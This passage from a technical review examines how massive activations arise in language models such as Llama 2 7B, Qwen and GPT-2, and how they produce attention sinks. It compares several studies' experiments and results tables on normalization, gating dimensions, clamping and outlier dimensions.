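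Mistral 7B fits this explanation poorly. As in any causal model, its first token attends only to itself, so attention applies a fixed map to it. But when *House of Cards* tested a short sentence without the beginning-of-sequence marker, the first word did not spike. Apparently, attending only to itself is not enough in every model, and the fixed map also has to send that token's vector in the direction that triggers the spike.

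### Why full stops and newlines spike

Unlike the first token, full stops and newlines can attend to earlier tokens, so their massive activations need a different explanation. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the RMSNorm gains in the early attention blocks. RMSNorm scales every vector to the same length and then multiplies each entry by a gain, so a vector whose large entries are in high-gain dimensions ends up longer. They report that, as a result, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many heads, whatever text came before. Each token then receives mostly its own value vector, much as the first token does, and the same fixed maps carry it towards s.

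This doesn't explain why only the first full stop or newline spikes in Llama 2 7B. All full stops have the same embedding, so if each one attended to itself regardless of the preceding text, they should all spike. Earlier tokens must therefore affect whether a full stop spikes. They also seem to matter in Mistral 7B, where putting the beginning-of-sequence marker at the start of a sentence removes the massive activations from the first full stop.

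### The gating dimension

Mao and colleagues question the assumption that SiLU leaves its input unchanged, and measured its effect at the first token in six models. They also propose that one dimension of the block's input, which they call the massive activation gating channel, controls the spike. The table gives results for both, with layers counted from one. The cosine compares the direction of the W_gate values before and after SiLU, and the length ratio compares their overall size; both would equal 1 if SiLU changed nothing.

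| Model | Layer | Gating dimension | Sign | Main units | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
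| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds only for Llama 2 7B, the model Sun, Canziani and colleagues used to work out their account in detail. DeepSeek's model comes close, but the assumption clearly fails for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

A low cosine is only weak evidence against the quadratic account. SiLU turns strongly negative values into values near zero, so the cosine falls whenever a model has many such values. The units that remain active still multiply two factors, and their output grows with the square of the input. The error is in the sum in Uₖ, which includes units that SiLU has switched off.

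The theorem of Mao and colleagues leaves those units out. Suppose dimension i of the block's input has the value c and everything else stays fixed. Unit j then has a W_gate value of c·W_gate[j,i] plus a constant. As c grows, SiLU of this value, divided by c, approaches W_gate[j,i] if that weight is positive and zero if it is negative. The unit's W_up value divided by c approaches W_up[j,i]. Multiplying the two and summing over units gives

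y = c²·y* + terms that grow more slowly, with y* = Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ

Here ωⱼ is column j of W_down scaled to length 1, and the coefficients are

αⱼ = W_gate[j,i] · W_up[j,i] · |column j of W_down| if W_gate[j,i] > 0, and αⱼ = 0 otherwise

(This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text has a single weight in place of the column in the last factor.) If c becomes very negative instead, the relevant units are those with negative W_gate weights, which is why some models in the table have a minus sign.

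The two accounts are more similar than their disagreement suggests. If the input is c in dimension i and zero elsewhere, the formula of Sun, Canziani and colleagues gives c² times the i-th diagonal entry of Uₖ. This matches component k of Mao and colleagues' result, except that it includes the units SiLU switches off. The gating dimension is thus roughly the special case in which the trigger direction s lies almost entirely along one dimension.

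Llama 3.2 1B provides an example of the theorem. Mao and colleagues gave the model sequences of five randomly chosen tokens without a beginning-of-sequence marker. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.807 in dimension 894 at the input to the step-up block, and all its other values were below 2 in absolute value. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in that dimension. For the first token, the block's output reached about 400.

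Squaring 8.807 gives 77.6, so an output of 400 would need a largest entry of about 5.2 in y*, if the limit formula is accurate at this size. The output for a token with a value of 1 in dimension 894 would then be only about 5. Nearly all of y* comes from unit 1417, which accounts for 99.98% of the squared length of the coefficient list α. Column 1417 of W_down is concentrated in a few dimensions and lies about 0.3 degrees from y*.

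To find the gating dimension, Mao and colleagues looked for the input dimension that differed most between the first and second tokens. In QwQ-32B, several of the dimensions with the largest differences already had massive activations, so the researchers chose the first one that didn't. Because massive activations were already present before the chosen block, the case for a single gating dimension is weaker in this model. The researchers acknowledge that explaining a few models may require several dimensions.

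### Does one dimension control the spike?

Mao and colleagues tested their claim in two ways. In the first, they fed the step-up block of Llama 3.2 1B random inputs with a few very large values and moved the largest value into a chosen dimension. Massive activations appeared when that dimension was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. This shows that a large value in dimension 894 can trigger a massive activation without the structure of real text, although the evidence would be more convincing with more than two comparison dimensions.

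The second test used ten ordinary sentences. The researchers changed only the first token's value in dimension 894, setting it to different numbers, and measured the average share of attention that token received in the next layer. With the original value of 8.81, the share was 0.89. It stayed near 0.89 for every replacement value of −2.5 or above and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below.

Setting dimension 894 to zero removes the supposed trigger completely, but the attention sink remains, which is a problem for the claim that this dimension controls the sink. Mao and colleagues say the massive activations also remain over this range, although their example uses a value of +25. The first token's other 2,047 dimensions must therefore push the block in the same direction, and only a strongly negative value in dimension 894 cancels their effect.

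We can roughly estimate the strength of this push. If the switch happens when the W_gate value of unit 1417 crosses zero, the other dimensions together contribute as much as a value between 2.5 and 7.5 in dimension 894 would. If the unit's W_up row is also parallel to its W_gate row, setting dimension 894 to zero would reduce the output from 400 to between 20 and 85. That is below the usual threshold of 100 but probably still large enough to dominate the token's normalized vector, which would explain why the sink hardly changes. The estimate could be checked by measuring the block's output with dimension 894 set to zero.

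On this evidence, dimension 894 is the largest component of the trigger direction and can set off the spike by itself, but the sink doesn't depend on it. This fits the account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues better than the idea of a single switch. The share of 0.46 is also hard to interpret, because in a sentence of ten tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average share of 0.29. Part of the 0.46 may therefore not reflect a sink.

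Mao and colleagues' intervention is still better evidence than timing, because they changed one number and saw the attention fall. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives both jump at around layer 2 of Llama 2, and infers that the first change triggers the second. But the two changes could have a common cause.

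### The part played by the RMSNorm gains

The gains of the preceding RMSNorm scale the input to the step-up block. For inputs this large, the block's output grows roughly with the square of its input, so tripling the gain of the gating dimension would make that dimension's contribution to the spike about nine times as large. Shi and colleagues argue that the gains and the feed-forward block produce massive activations together.

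The main example is Qwen3 4B, where the jump occurs in layer 7. In earlier layers, the first token's vector is about as long after RMSNorm as other tokens' vectors, but in layer 7 it is much longer. RMSNorm's gains must cause the difference, since dividing by the root-mean-square size alone would leave all the vectors equally long. The dimensions with the largest gains do account for a larger share of the squared length of the first token's vector than of other tokens' vectors.

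Shi and colleagues also removed each component in turn. Without the RMSNorm step, the massive activations remained throughout the network but were much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, the activations still emerged in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the activations and that RMSNorm controls their size.

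Neither test is clean. Removing RMSNorm takes away the division as well as the gains, so it doesn't isolate the gains. Setting all the gains to 1 and keeping the division would be a better test. Massive activations can emerge without the feed-forward block, which is hard to reconcile with the title's claim that a single layer explains them all. The result about the gains doesn't conflict with the quadratic account, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the gains into the weights before they compute Uₖ.

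Shi and colleagues used the gains to design a masking method called WeMask. In layers after the jump, it zeroes the entries of the spike token's vector in the dimensions where the RMSNorm before attention has the largest gains. This is meant to make the nearly constant vector less rigid. On a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, masking 10% of the dimensions raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.43% to 64.91% without further training. Masking 70% gave 64.63%, and masking all of them gave 37.89%.

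The comparison with other masks is more informative. The table shows accuracy on PIQA and on ARC-C, a set of difficult school science questions.

| Entries set to zero | PIQA | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| Random | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Largest activations | 49.2% | 29.1% |
| Largest gains (WeMask) | 81.0% | 87.5% |

Masking the largest activations removes the massive ones and ruins the model. WeMask doesn't harm the model even when it masks most dimensions, so the spike dimensions probably have small gains before attention and are among those it leaves alone. If so, something other than weakening the spike must explain WeMask's small benefit.

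The benefit may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers chose the best masking rate separately for each benchmark. On a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, applying WeMask without further training slightly lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks they report.

### How late blocks cancel the values

In Llama 2 7B, the large matrices Uₖ in the step-down block suggest that a similar amplifier produces the values that cancel the spike. In Llama 3 8B, the cancellation happens only in the last block.

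The quadratic account explains the rise better than the cancellation. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the only step-down block in Qwen3 14B is number 79, an attention block, so a feed-forward amplifier cannot be producing the cancellation there. Attention blocks also contribute to the cancellation in Llama 2 13B and both Qwen2.5 models.

Even in Llama 2 7B, it isn't obvious how one block can cancel spikes of different sizes. If the model's four massive activations form two pairs with the same proportions, one at each token, the block has to subtract about 2,622 and 1,547 at one token and about 802 and 477 at the other. But normalizing the block's input makes the large entries almost identical at the two tokens, so a block that responded only to those entries would subtract almost the same amounts from both. The small entries still differ after normalization. For example, an entry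 of 0.2 becomes about 0.004 at the token with the larger spike and 0.014 at the other. The block may use these differences to subtract the right amounts, but the amplifier formula alone doesn't show how.

Massive activations can also reappear after the cancellation. Shi and colleagues saw this at the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3 4B, and they have no explanation for it.

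## How a massive activation becomes an attention sink

In Llama 2 7B, the two spike tokens begin to draw most of the attention in the attention block of layer 3, the first block to read the residual stream after the step-up block. The sink depends less on the size of the spike than on how RMSNorm changes the rest of the token's vector.

### The same vector at every spike token

In the texts that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured, the two largest activations averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. A token with these two values and 0.2 in each of its other 4,094 dimensions has a root-mean-square size of

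√( (2,556.8² + 1,507.0² + 4,094 · 0.2²) / 4,096 ) ≈ 46.4

Before applying the gain, RMSNorm turns the two large entries into about 55 and −32.5, and a typical entry of 0.2 into 0.004. An ordinary token's normalized vector has the same length, 64, but spreads it over thousands of entries that are typically around 1 in size.

The division also removes differences in the size of the spike and keeps only the ratio between the two large entries. If both entries were ten times smaller, the root-mean-square size would be about 4.6, and the normalized entries would again be about 55 and −32.5. The model's other two massive activations, 802 and 477, shrink to 55.0 and 32.7. If they belong to the same dimensions at the second spike token, the two tokens have nearly identical vectors after normalization.

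The variation between texts is consistent with this account. The two largest activations have standard deviations of 141 and 83, each 5.5% of its mean. Equal percentages would be expected if the two values rise and fall in proportion, and RMSNorm cancels such variation.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the spike tokens' vectors in Llama 2 7B point in different directions before the step-up block but in nearly the same direction after it, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Other kinds of normalization can have the same effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues found it in Microsoft's Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, an older operation that subtracts the mean before dividing.

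The gains are the same for every token, so they rescale the two entries without making the spike tokens differ from one another. Since the massive activations stay in the stream until block 62, every attention block from layer 3 to layer 31 receives some version of this vector. Shi and colleagues likewise found that the activations keep a stable direction once formed, and argue that this constrains later attention blocks.

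### From a constant key to a gap in the scores

With the gains folded into a head's key matrix W_K, the key of a spike token is approximately

k ≈ 55.1 · (column 2533 of W_K) − 32.5 · (column 1415 of W_K)

The other 4,094 dimensions add very little to the key. If all the weights in W_K had a similar size w and random signs, the two large entries would contribute about 64w to each entry of the key, and all the others together about 0.3w. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two directions, although each key in this model has 128 dimensions.

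For the token to become a sink, this key has to score higher than the other keys for almost every query. Suppose a query gives the spike token a score that is higher by Δ than the scores of n other tokens, which all score the same. Softmax then gives the spike token a share of

a = 1 / (1 + n · e^(−Δ))

With 63 other tokens, a gap of 4.1 gives the spike token half of the attention, and a gap of 6.3 gives it 90%. With 4,095 other tokens, the gap must be 8.3 to give it half. A constant key makes such gaps easier to produce, because the head can learn a W_Q that gives most queries a similar component along one fixed direction, whatever the text.

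Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the attention scores before softmax over the heads of each layer in Llama 2 7B. Scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for the spike tokens were slightly positive. The sink therefore seems to attract attention because the other tokens score low, so its own match with the query doesn't have to be strong. They also found that the entries within a spike token's query, key and value vary much less than those of other tokens. If these entries are all small, the key's score with any query will be close to zero, which is still higher than the negative scores of other tokens.

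This account leaves out the rotation that Llama applies to queries and keys. Because of that rotation, even a constant key gives a score that depends on how far the query is from the sink, so the gap can't be exactly constant along a text.

### Why only some heads form sinks

All 32 heads in a layer receive the same normalized vector, so the difference between sink heads and other heads must come from their W_Q and W_K. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that a head forms a sink when the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key of the spike tokens than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries lie at least as close to the ordinary keys, and attention depends on the content of the text.

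Their direct evidence is a t-SNE plot of the queries and keys of one sink head and one non-sink head. t-SNE flattens vectors into two dimensions, keeping neighbours together but distorting larger distances. Attention scores also depend on dot products, so a key with a large norm can score higher than one closer to the query. The plot therefore illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

The training experiments are more informative. If a sink needs the spike tokens' key to be well separated from all other keys, sinks should form less easily in heads with few entries. The experiments used 7B models in which the number of heads times the entries per head was always 4,096. The sink ratio is the percentage of heads that have a sink.

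| Heads | Entries per head | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 11.0% | 1,205 | 10.7 |
| 256 | 16 | 30.8% | 1,750 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 32 | 41.1% | 1,916 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | 2,523 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 16 | 256 | 52.1% | 3,429 | 10.1 |

The model with the smallest heads still has an activation of 1,205. That should be large enough to give its spike tokens a nearly constant vector, yet only about one head in nine has a sink. Perplexity also improves as the heads get larger, so the models with larger heads might have more sinks because they are better overall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team's attention-only model had a worse perplexity of 10.8 and a sink ratio of 73.9%.

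Whether a head has a sink can also depend on the text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. On ordinary text, three of these heads in GPT-2 give 79% to 97% of their attention to the beginning-of-sequence marker. But when the input was a random sequence followed by an exact copy, induction heads reading the copy gave as much as 84% to 93% of their attention to the matching place in the original. Apparently, a sink head can attend to content when a key matches its query well enough to close the gap with the sink's score.

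### Near-constant value updates

The large share of attention also determines what the head adds to other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the head's output for token t into two parts, with C as the set of spike tokens:

output = Σ aₜₛ vₛ (for s in C) + Σ aₜₛ vₛ (for all other s)

A spike token's value is W_V times the same sparse vector, so it is nearly the same for all spike tokens and all texts. If v* is this common value and Aₜ is the total share of attention that goes to the spike tokens, their contribution to the head's output is Aₜ · v*. When Aₜ is nearly constant, this contribution adds almost the same vector to every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe it as an implicit bias term. A bias term is normally a stored constant that a layer adds to its output, and Llama 2's attention blocks have none.

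A plot of the first part for the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", in which "Summer" and the first full stop are the spike tokens, shows that it is nearly identical at every later token. Four other short inputs gave very similar results in layers 3, 15 and 30, although the vector differs from layer to layer. This is a small set of texts, but the constant vector follows from the arithmetic of RMSNorm, so longer texts would probably not give very different results.

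The bias is constant only when Aₜ is. If an induction head reduces its attention on the sink from 90% to 10%, the added vector shrinks to a ninth of its size, and the share left for all other tokens grows from 10% to 90%. The sink therefore also controls how much the rest of the text contributes, which a true bias term can't do.

The added vector may be small as well. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) report that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors in the models they trained. Several earlier studies found the same in other models. Before the gain is applied, a spike token's normalized vector is as long as any other token's, so a short value vector must come from small gains, small entries in the two relevant columns of W_V, or two contributions that nearly cancel. Only experiments on the model's performance can show whether it benefits from the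 constant vector or from attending to almost nothing.

### Models trained with other kinds of normalization

The mechanism described so far relies on pre-norm, in which a model normalizes only the copy of the stream that enters each block. To test whether sinks depend on pre-norm, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models that differed only in their normalization. They state a budget of 100 billion tokens per model, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion.

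| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. With gains of 1, a block can then add at most 64 to any dimension, so reaching a value of 520 takes at least nine blocks or some large gains. The query-key variant normalizes only the queries and keys at the block's input. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squeezes each entry separately into a fixed range. A very large entry then has no effect on the others, so the model can't use it to produce a sparse vector.

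The researchers conclude that sinks can exist without massive activations. The sandwich norm result alone is weak evidence for this, because the model could be using the usual mechanism with a smaller spike. Its value of 520 is still well above 100, and a spike a tenth the size of the one in Llama 2 7B would give almost the same normalized vector.

The other two models are better evidence. In the query-key variant, the largest value is below the threshold of 100, yet the sink ratio hardly changes. With DynamicTanh, the largest value is slightly above 100, but the step that turns a spike into a constant vector is missing, and the model has more sinks than the baseline. The sink ratio used here counts a sink at any position in the first half of the text, so it doesn't show where the sink is, but the DynamicTanh model's attention patterns confirm that it is still the first token. The paper doesn't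 identify how the model produces this sink.

Spikes nearly disappear in the query-key variant, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues also take as confirmation that the spikes serve mainly to influence queries and keys. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the variant also changes what the value matrices and feed-forward blocks receive.

### Evidence from the training signal

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different route, and they suggest that sinks may cause massive activations during training. Training adjusts a model with gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the error. When later tokens attend to token s, their gradients flow back to its value in the same proportions:

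gradient at vₛ = Σ aₜₛ · (gradient at the head's output for token t), with the sum over t ≥ s

A sink therefore collects gradients from most of the text. In the models the researchers examined, the gradient at the first token's normalized vector was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. RMSNorm shrinks a gradient passing back to the residual stream, roughly in proportion to the size of the token's vector. If the vector's root-mean-square size is 46 and RMSNorm's gains are 1, at most about 2% of the gradient reaches the stream. A model could thus learn large activations because they reduce the effect of the concentrated gradient on the stream.

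To test this, the team trained models with an extra function that weakened the gradient of short value vectors. Because the function also shrinks the values themselves, they trained a 300-million-parameter control model in which it affected only the gradients. In both versions the sinks remained, but the first token's vector was clearly shorter than in normally trained models. The full version gave the same result at one billion parameters.

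The control leaves the model's forward computation unchanged, so the shorter vectors must come from the change in training. But the researchers report only a reduction in spikes. As with sandwich norm, a smaller spike might still be large enough to produce a constant vector.

This account is consistent with the one for Llama 2 7B. A sink could help a spike grow during training, and the sink in the finished model could then depend on that spike.

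### Removing the spikes from trained models

Removing a trained model's massive activations and measuring its attention again can show what the model relies on. Li did this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m (an open research model from EleutherAI) and Llama 3 8B. In each model, Li held the three dimensions with massive activations at zero or at their median for the layer, wherever a block reads the stream. The table shows the average share of attention on the beginning-of-sequence marker and the cross-entropy (the natural logarithm of perplexity).

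| Model | Dimensions | Attention before | Attention after | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 138, 378, 447 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 130, 357, 966 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

The sink disappears in Llama 3 8B but survives in the other two models. As a control, Li zeroed three random dimensions instead. This left the attention in Llama 3 8B unchanged to three decimals and raised the cross-entropy of the three models by at most 0.18. Zeroing three arbitrary dimensions therefore isn't enough to produce the effect, but the controls don't establish that the effect is specific to massive activations, because zeroing a small value is a much smaller change than zeroing one in the hundreds or thousands.

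In Llama 3 8B, clamping seems to have erased nearly all the structure of the model's attention, including the sink. The average entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, rose from 1.37 to 3.84, close to the 3.88 of perfectly even attention. Li calls the effect surgical because the average share that tokens give to themselves and to the previous token barely changed (from 0.047 to 0.044 and from 0.046 to 0.040). But perfectly even attention would produce almost the same shares. In texts of 128 tokens, the length Li used, it would give an average of 0.042 to the first token, 0.042 to the token itself and about 0.035 to the previous one. The cross-entropy of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 that results from treating every token in the vocabulary as equally likely.

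The experiment still shows that the sink of Llama 3 8B depends on these three dimensions. GPT-2 and Pythia were also badly damaged but kept their sinks, so a sink doesn't vanish just because a model stops working. Li used eight texts and clamped the dimensions at every token throughout the network. A cleaner test would change the three values only at the spike token and only before one attention block.

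Li concludes that the causal direction depends on the architecture. Models with RMSNorm and full rotation of queries and keys carry the sink through a few dimensions, while models with LayerNorm produce it in some other way. The cause of this clear split between the three models is uncertain because they differ in other ways too. Llama 3 8B is about twenty times larger than Pythia-410m, and GPT-2 has a learned bias in its queries that Llama lacks.

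### How GPT-2 produces its sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the same GPT-2 model to the query bias and two steps that align the first token's key with it. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into very large values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices then convert these values into a key that points in the same direction as the query bias. Because the bias is part of every query, it raises the first token's attention score by the same amount whichever token the query comes from.

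The researchers tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, including ordinary language, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11, they measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive 0.034.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the token embedding at position 1 to zero | 0.561 |
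| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set the key weights of the three dimensions to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights of three random dimensions to zero | 0.563 |

A token's position matters far more than its identity. The three dimensions contribute to the sink, but about two thirds of it remains when the key matrices don't use them.

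This seems to conflict with Li, who removed the same three dimensions and saw no reduction. The two changes affect normalization differently, which may explain the conflict. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the key weights to zero, the large values stayed in the residual stream, so LayerNorm still made the first token's other entries very small. When Li removed the large values, the other entries became much larger after normalization, and some could have carried the information that this is the first token. Repeating Li's experiment with LayerNorm's original divisor would test this explanation.

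None of the three parts is necessary in every model. Llama models have sinks without query biases, and other researchers have found sinks in models without feed-forward blocks and in models without positional information. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that sinks form from whichever parts an architecture has. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* gives another example, in which removing the sink token's value vector restored the sinks after massive activations had been fully suppressed.

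### How far the connection extends

*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version of the study by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, identifies pre-norm as the key choice that lets massive activations and attention sinks occur together. For pretrained Llama models, the evidence supports a causal chain in which normalization turns the spike into a constant key, and that key produces a sink. But pre-norm alone doesn't guarantee that a sink depends on the spike, because GPT-2 and Pythia also use pre-norm and kept their sinks when their spikes were clamped.

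Large spikes don't guarantee sinks either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one pre-norm model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text. Its largest activation reached 38,470, ten times the baseline, but its sink ratio was 13.0%, compared with the baseline's 46.0%. Another model, trained only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096, had a largest activation of 7,193 and a sink ratio of 1.2%. The researchers measured the ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and these models were never trained to make predictions that early, so the figures may understate how many sinks form later in a text. Even so, a large spike isn't enough to make a head attend to it, because the head must separately learn queries that favour the spike token's key.

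## Testing what the extreme values contribute

To test whether a model depends on a value, researchers run the model normally up to a chosen layer, overwrite the value, run the remaining layers on the altered residual stream, and measure how much worse the predictions become. As a control, they make the same change to an equal number of ordinary values.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

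Sun, Chen and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B and 13B. They changed the massive activations once, in the layer where these values first appear, and let the later layers compute as usual. One version set each value to zero, and the other set it to its average over 100 sequences. They measured perplexity on WikiText, C4 and PG-19 (a collection of old books), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

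| Model and change | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| 7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| 7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| 13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40%, because three of the tests have two options per question and the other two usually have four. Setting at most four values to zero therefore reduced both models to guessing. Zeroing the same number of roughly median-sized values had no effect.

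The zero test shows that the trained models need something in these positions, but it doesn't show what the values do. The control is also a much smaller change than the test, as in Li's experiment. Without the massive activations, RMSNorm no longer shrinks the first token's other entries, so layer 3 receives a vector unlike any that training produced at this position. The collapse could come from losing a useful constant, from the disruption caused by the unfamiliar vector, or from both.

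The mean test shows that the models don't need the extreme values to vary between texts. These values vary little, especially in the 13B model, where the standard deviation is about 1% of the mean. In the 7B model, RMSNorm also cancels most of the variation, so the later blocks receive almost the same input as in the unmodified model.

So a constant is enough, but the test doesn't show that the constant has to be close to 2,557. Halving both values would help test that. The normalized vector would hardly change, so if the values matter only through RMSNorm, most of the network should work as before.

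### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

An outlier dimension is large at many tokens, so the test for its contribution sets it to zero throughout the text. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) did this to dimensions 308 and 381 in every layer of BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once and learns by predicting hidden words. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions instead left it at 84.5%.

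The values in BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 correlate with the token's frequency in the training data much more strongly than values in random dimensions do. For dimension 381, the correlation is highest in the middle layers, where disabling the dimension also does the most damage. But for dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in the first layers, while disabling it hurts word prediction most in the last ones. Frequency therefore can't fully explain why BERT needs both dimensions.

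Disabling them also removed the pattern in which many heads attend to punctuation and the special markers around BERT's input. This resembles the loss of an attention sink. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the outliers in BERT largely correspond to massive activations in models that generate text from left to right. If so, the BERT results may be better evidence about massive activations than about the outlier dimensions of Llama 2.

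Puccetti and colleagues also mention an earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues that BERT recovers completely if its outlier dimensions are removed before fine-tuning. The damage thus seems to occur because the rest of the trained network relies on these dimensions. With further training, the network can learn to perform the same function another way.

In left-to-right models, some outlier dimensions affect the output directly. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. The researchers counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all values in that layer. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly, and how many different tokens it predicted, before and after they set these dimensions to zero.

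| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Different tokens before | Different tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
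| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, the outlier dimensions make common tokens more likely to be predicted. When the researchers kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was still right 4.7% of the time. The other three models fit this pattern less well. OPT and Gemma work almost as well without their outlier dimensions, and StableLM predicts far fewer different tokens without them.

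BERT does the opposite, predicting frequent words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Most of their last-layer outlier dimensions aren't outliers in earlier layers, so these results may not apply to the ten outlier dimensions of Llama 2 7B, which were chosen because they were large in more than a quarter of the layers.

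### A dimension that is large at every token

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found an extreme outlier dimension in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps. Dimension 3848 is large at every position through the first half of the layers, and up to five times as large as the next largest outlier.

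Removing this dimension from LLaDA reduced its accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0% and made it repeat a single word endlessly. Removing the largest dimension of Llama 3.1 8B, number 291, lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%. The researchers conclude that LLaDA depends on a single dimension in a way that ordinary language models don't.

The comparison doesn't quite support this. The researchers chose dimension 291 by averaging over tokens, which hides massive activations, and it isn't one of the three spike dimensions of the closely related Llama 3 8B. When Li clamped those three, Llama 3 8B stopped working too. LLaDA is unusual in that its critical dimension is large at every token.

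Conzelmann and colleagues compare dimension 3848 to a learned constant bias. Setting the dimension to its mean would test this, because that should leave a constant unchanged. They attribute the pattern to diffusion training, based on a comparison of two 160-million-parameter models that differ only in training objective. Another diffusion model, DREAM-7B, doesn't share LLaDA's pattern, but it started from the weights of an ordinary Qwen model.

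### What attention sinks might be for

Researchers have proposed several functions for attention sinks and the outliers that accompany them. Some of the proposals are compatible, but they lead to different predictions.

| Proposed function | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Sinks store a constant that attention adds to other tokens | The value vector of the sink matters |
| Sinks absorb attention that a head has no use for | Sinks disappear if attention shares needn't add up to one |
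| Sinks limit the mixing of information between tokens | Larger models and longer training texts produce more sinks |
| Sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens | Training only on predictions late in a text produces fewer sinks |
| Sinks tag the tokens that attend to them | Swapping the value vectors of two sinks changes later layers |
| Outliers shrink other values through normalization | Capping outliers harms a model that can't rescale values in another way |

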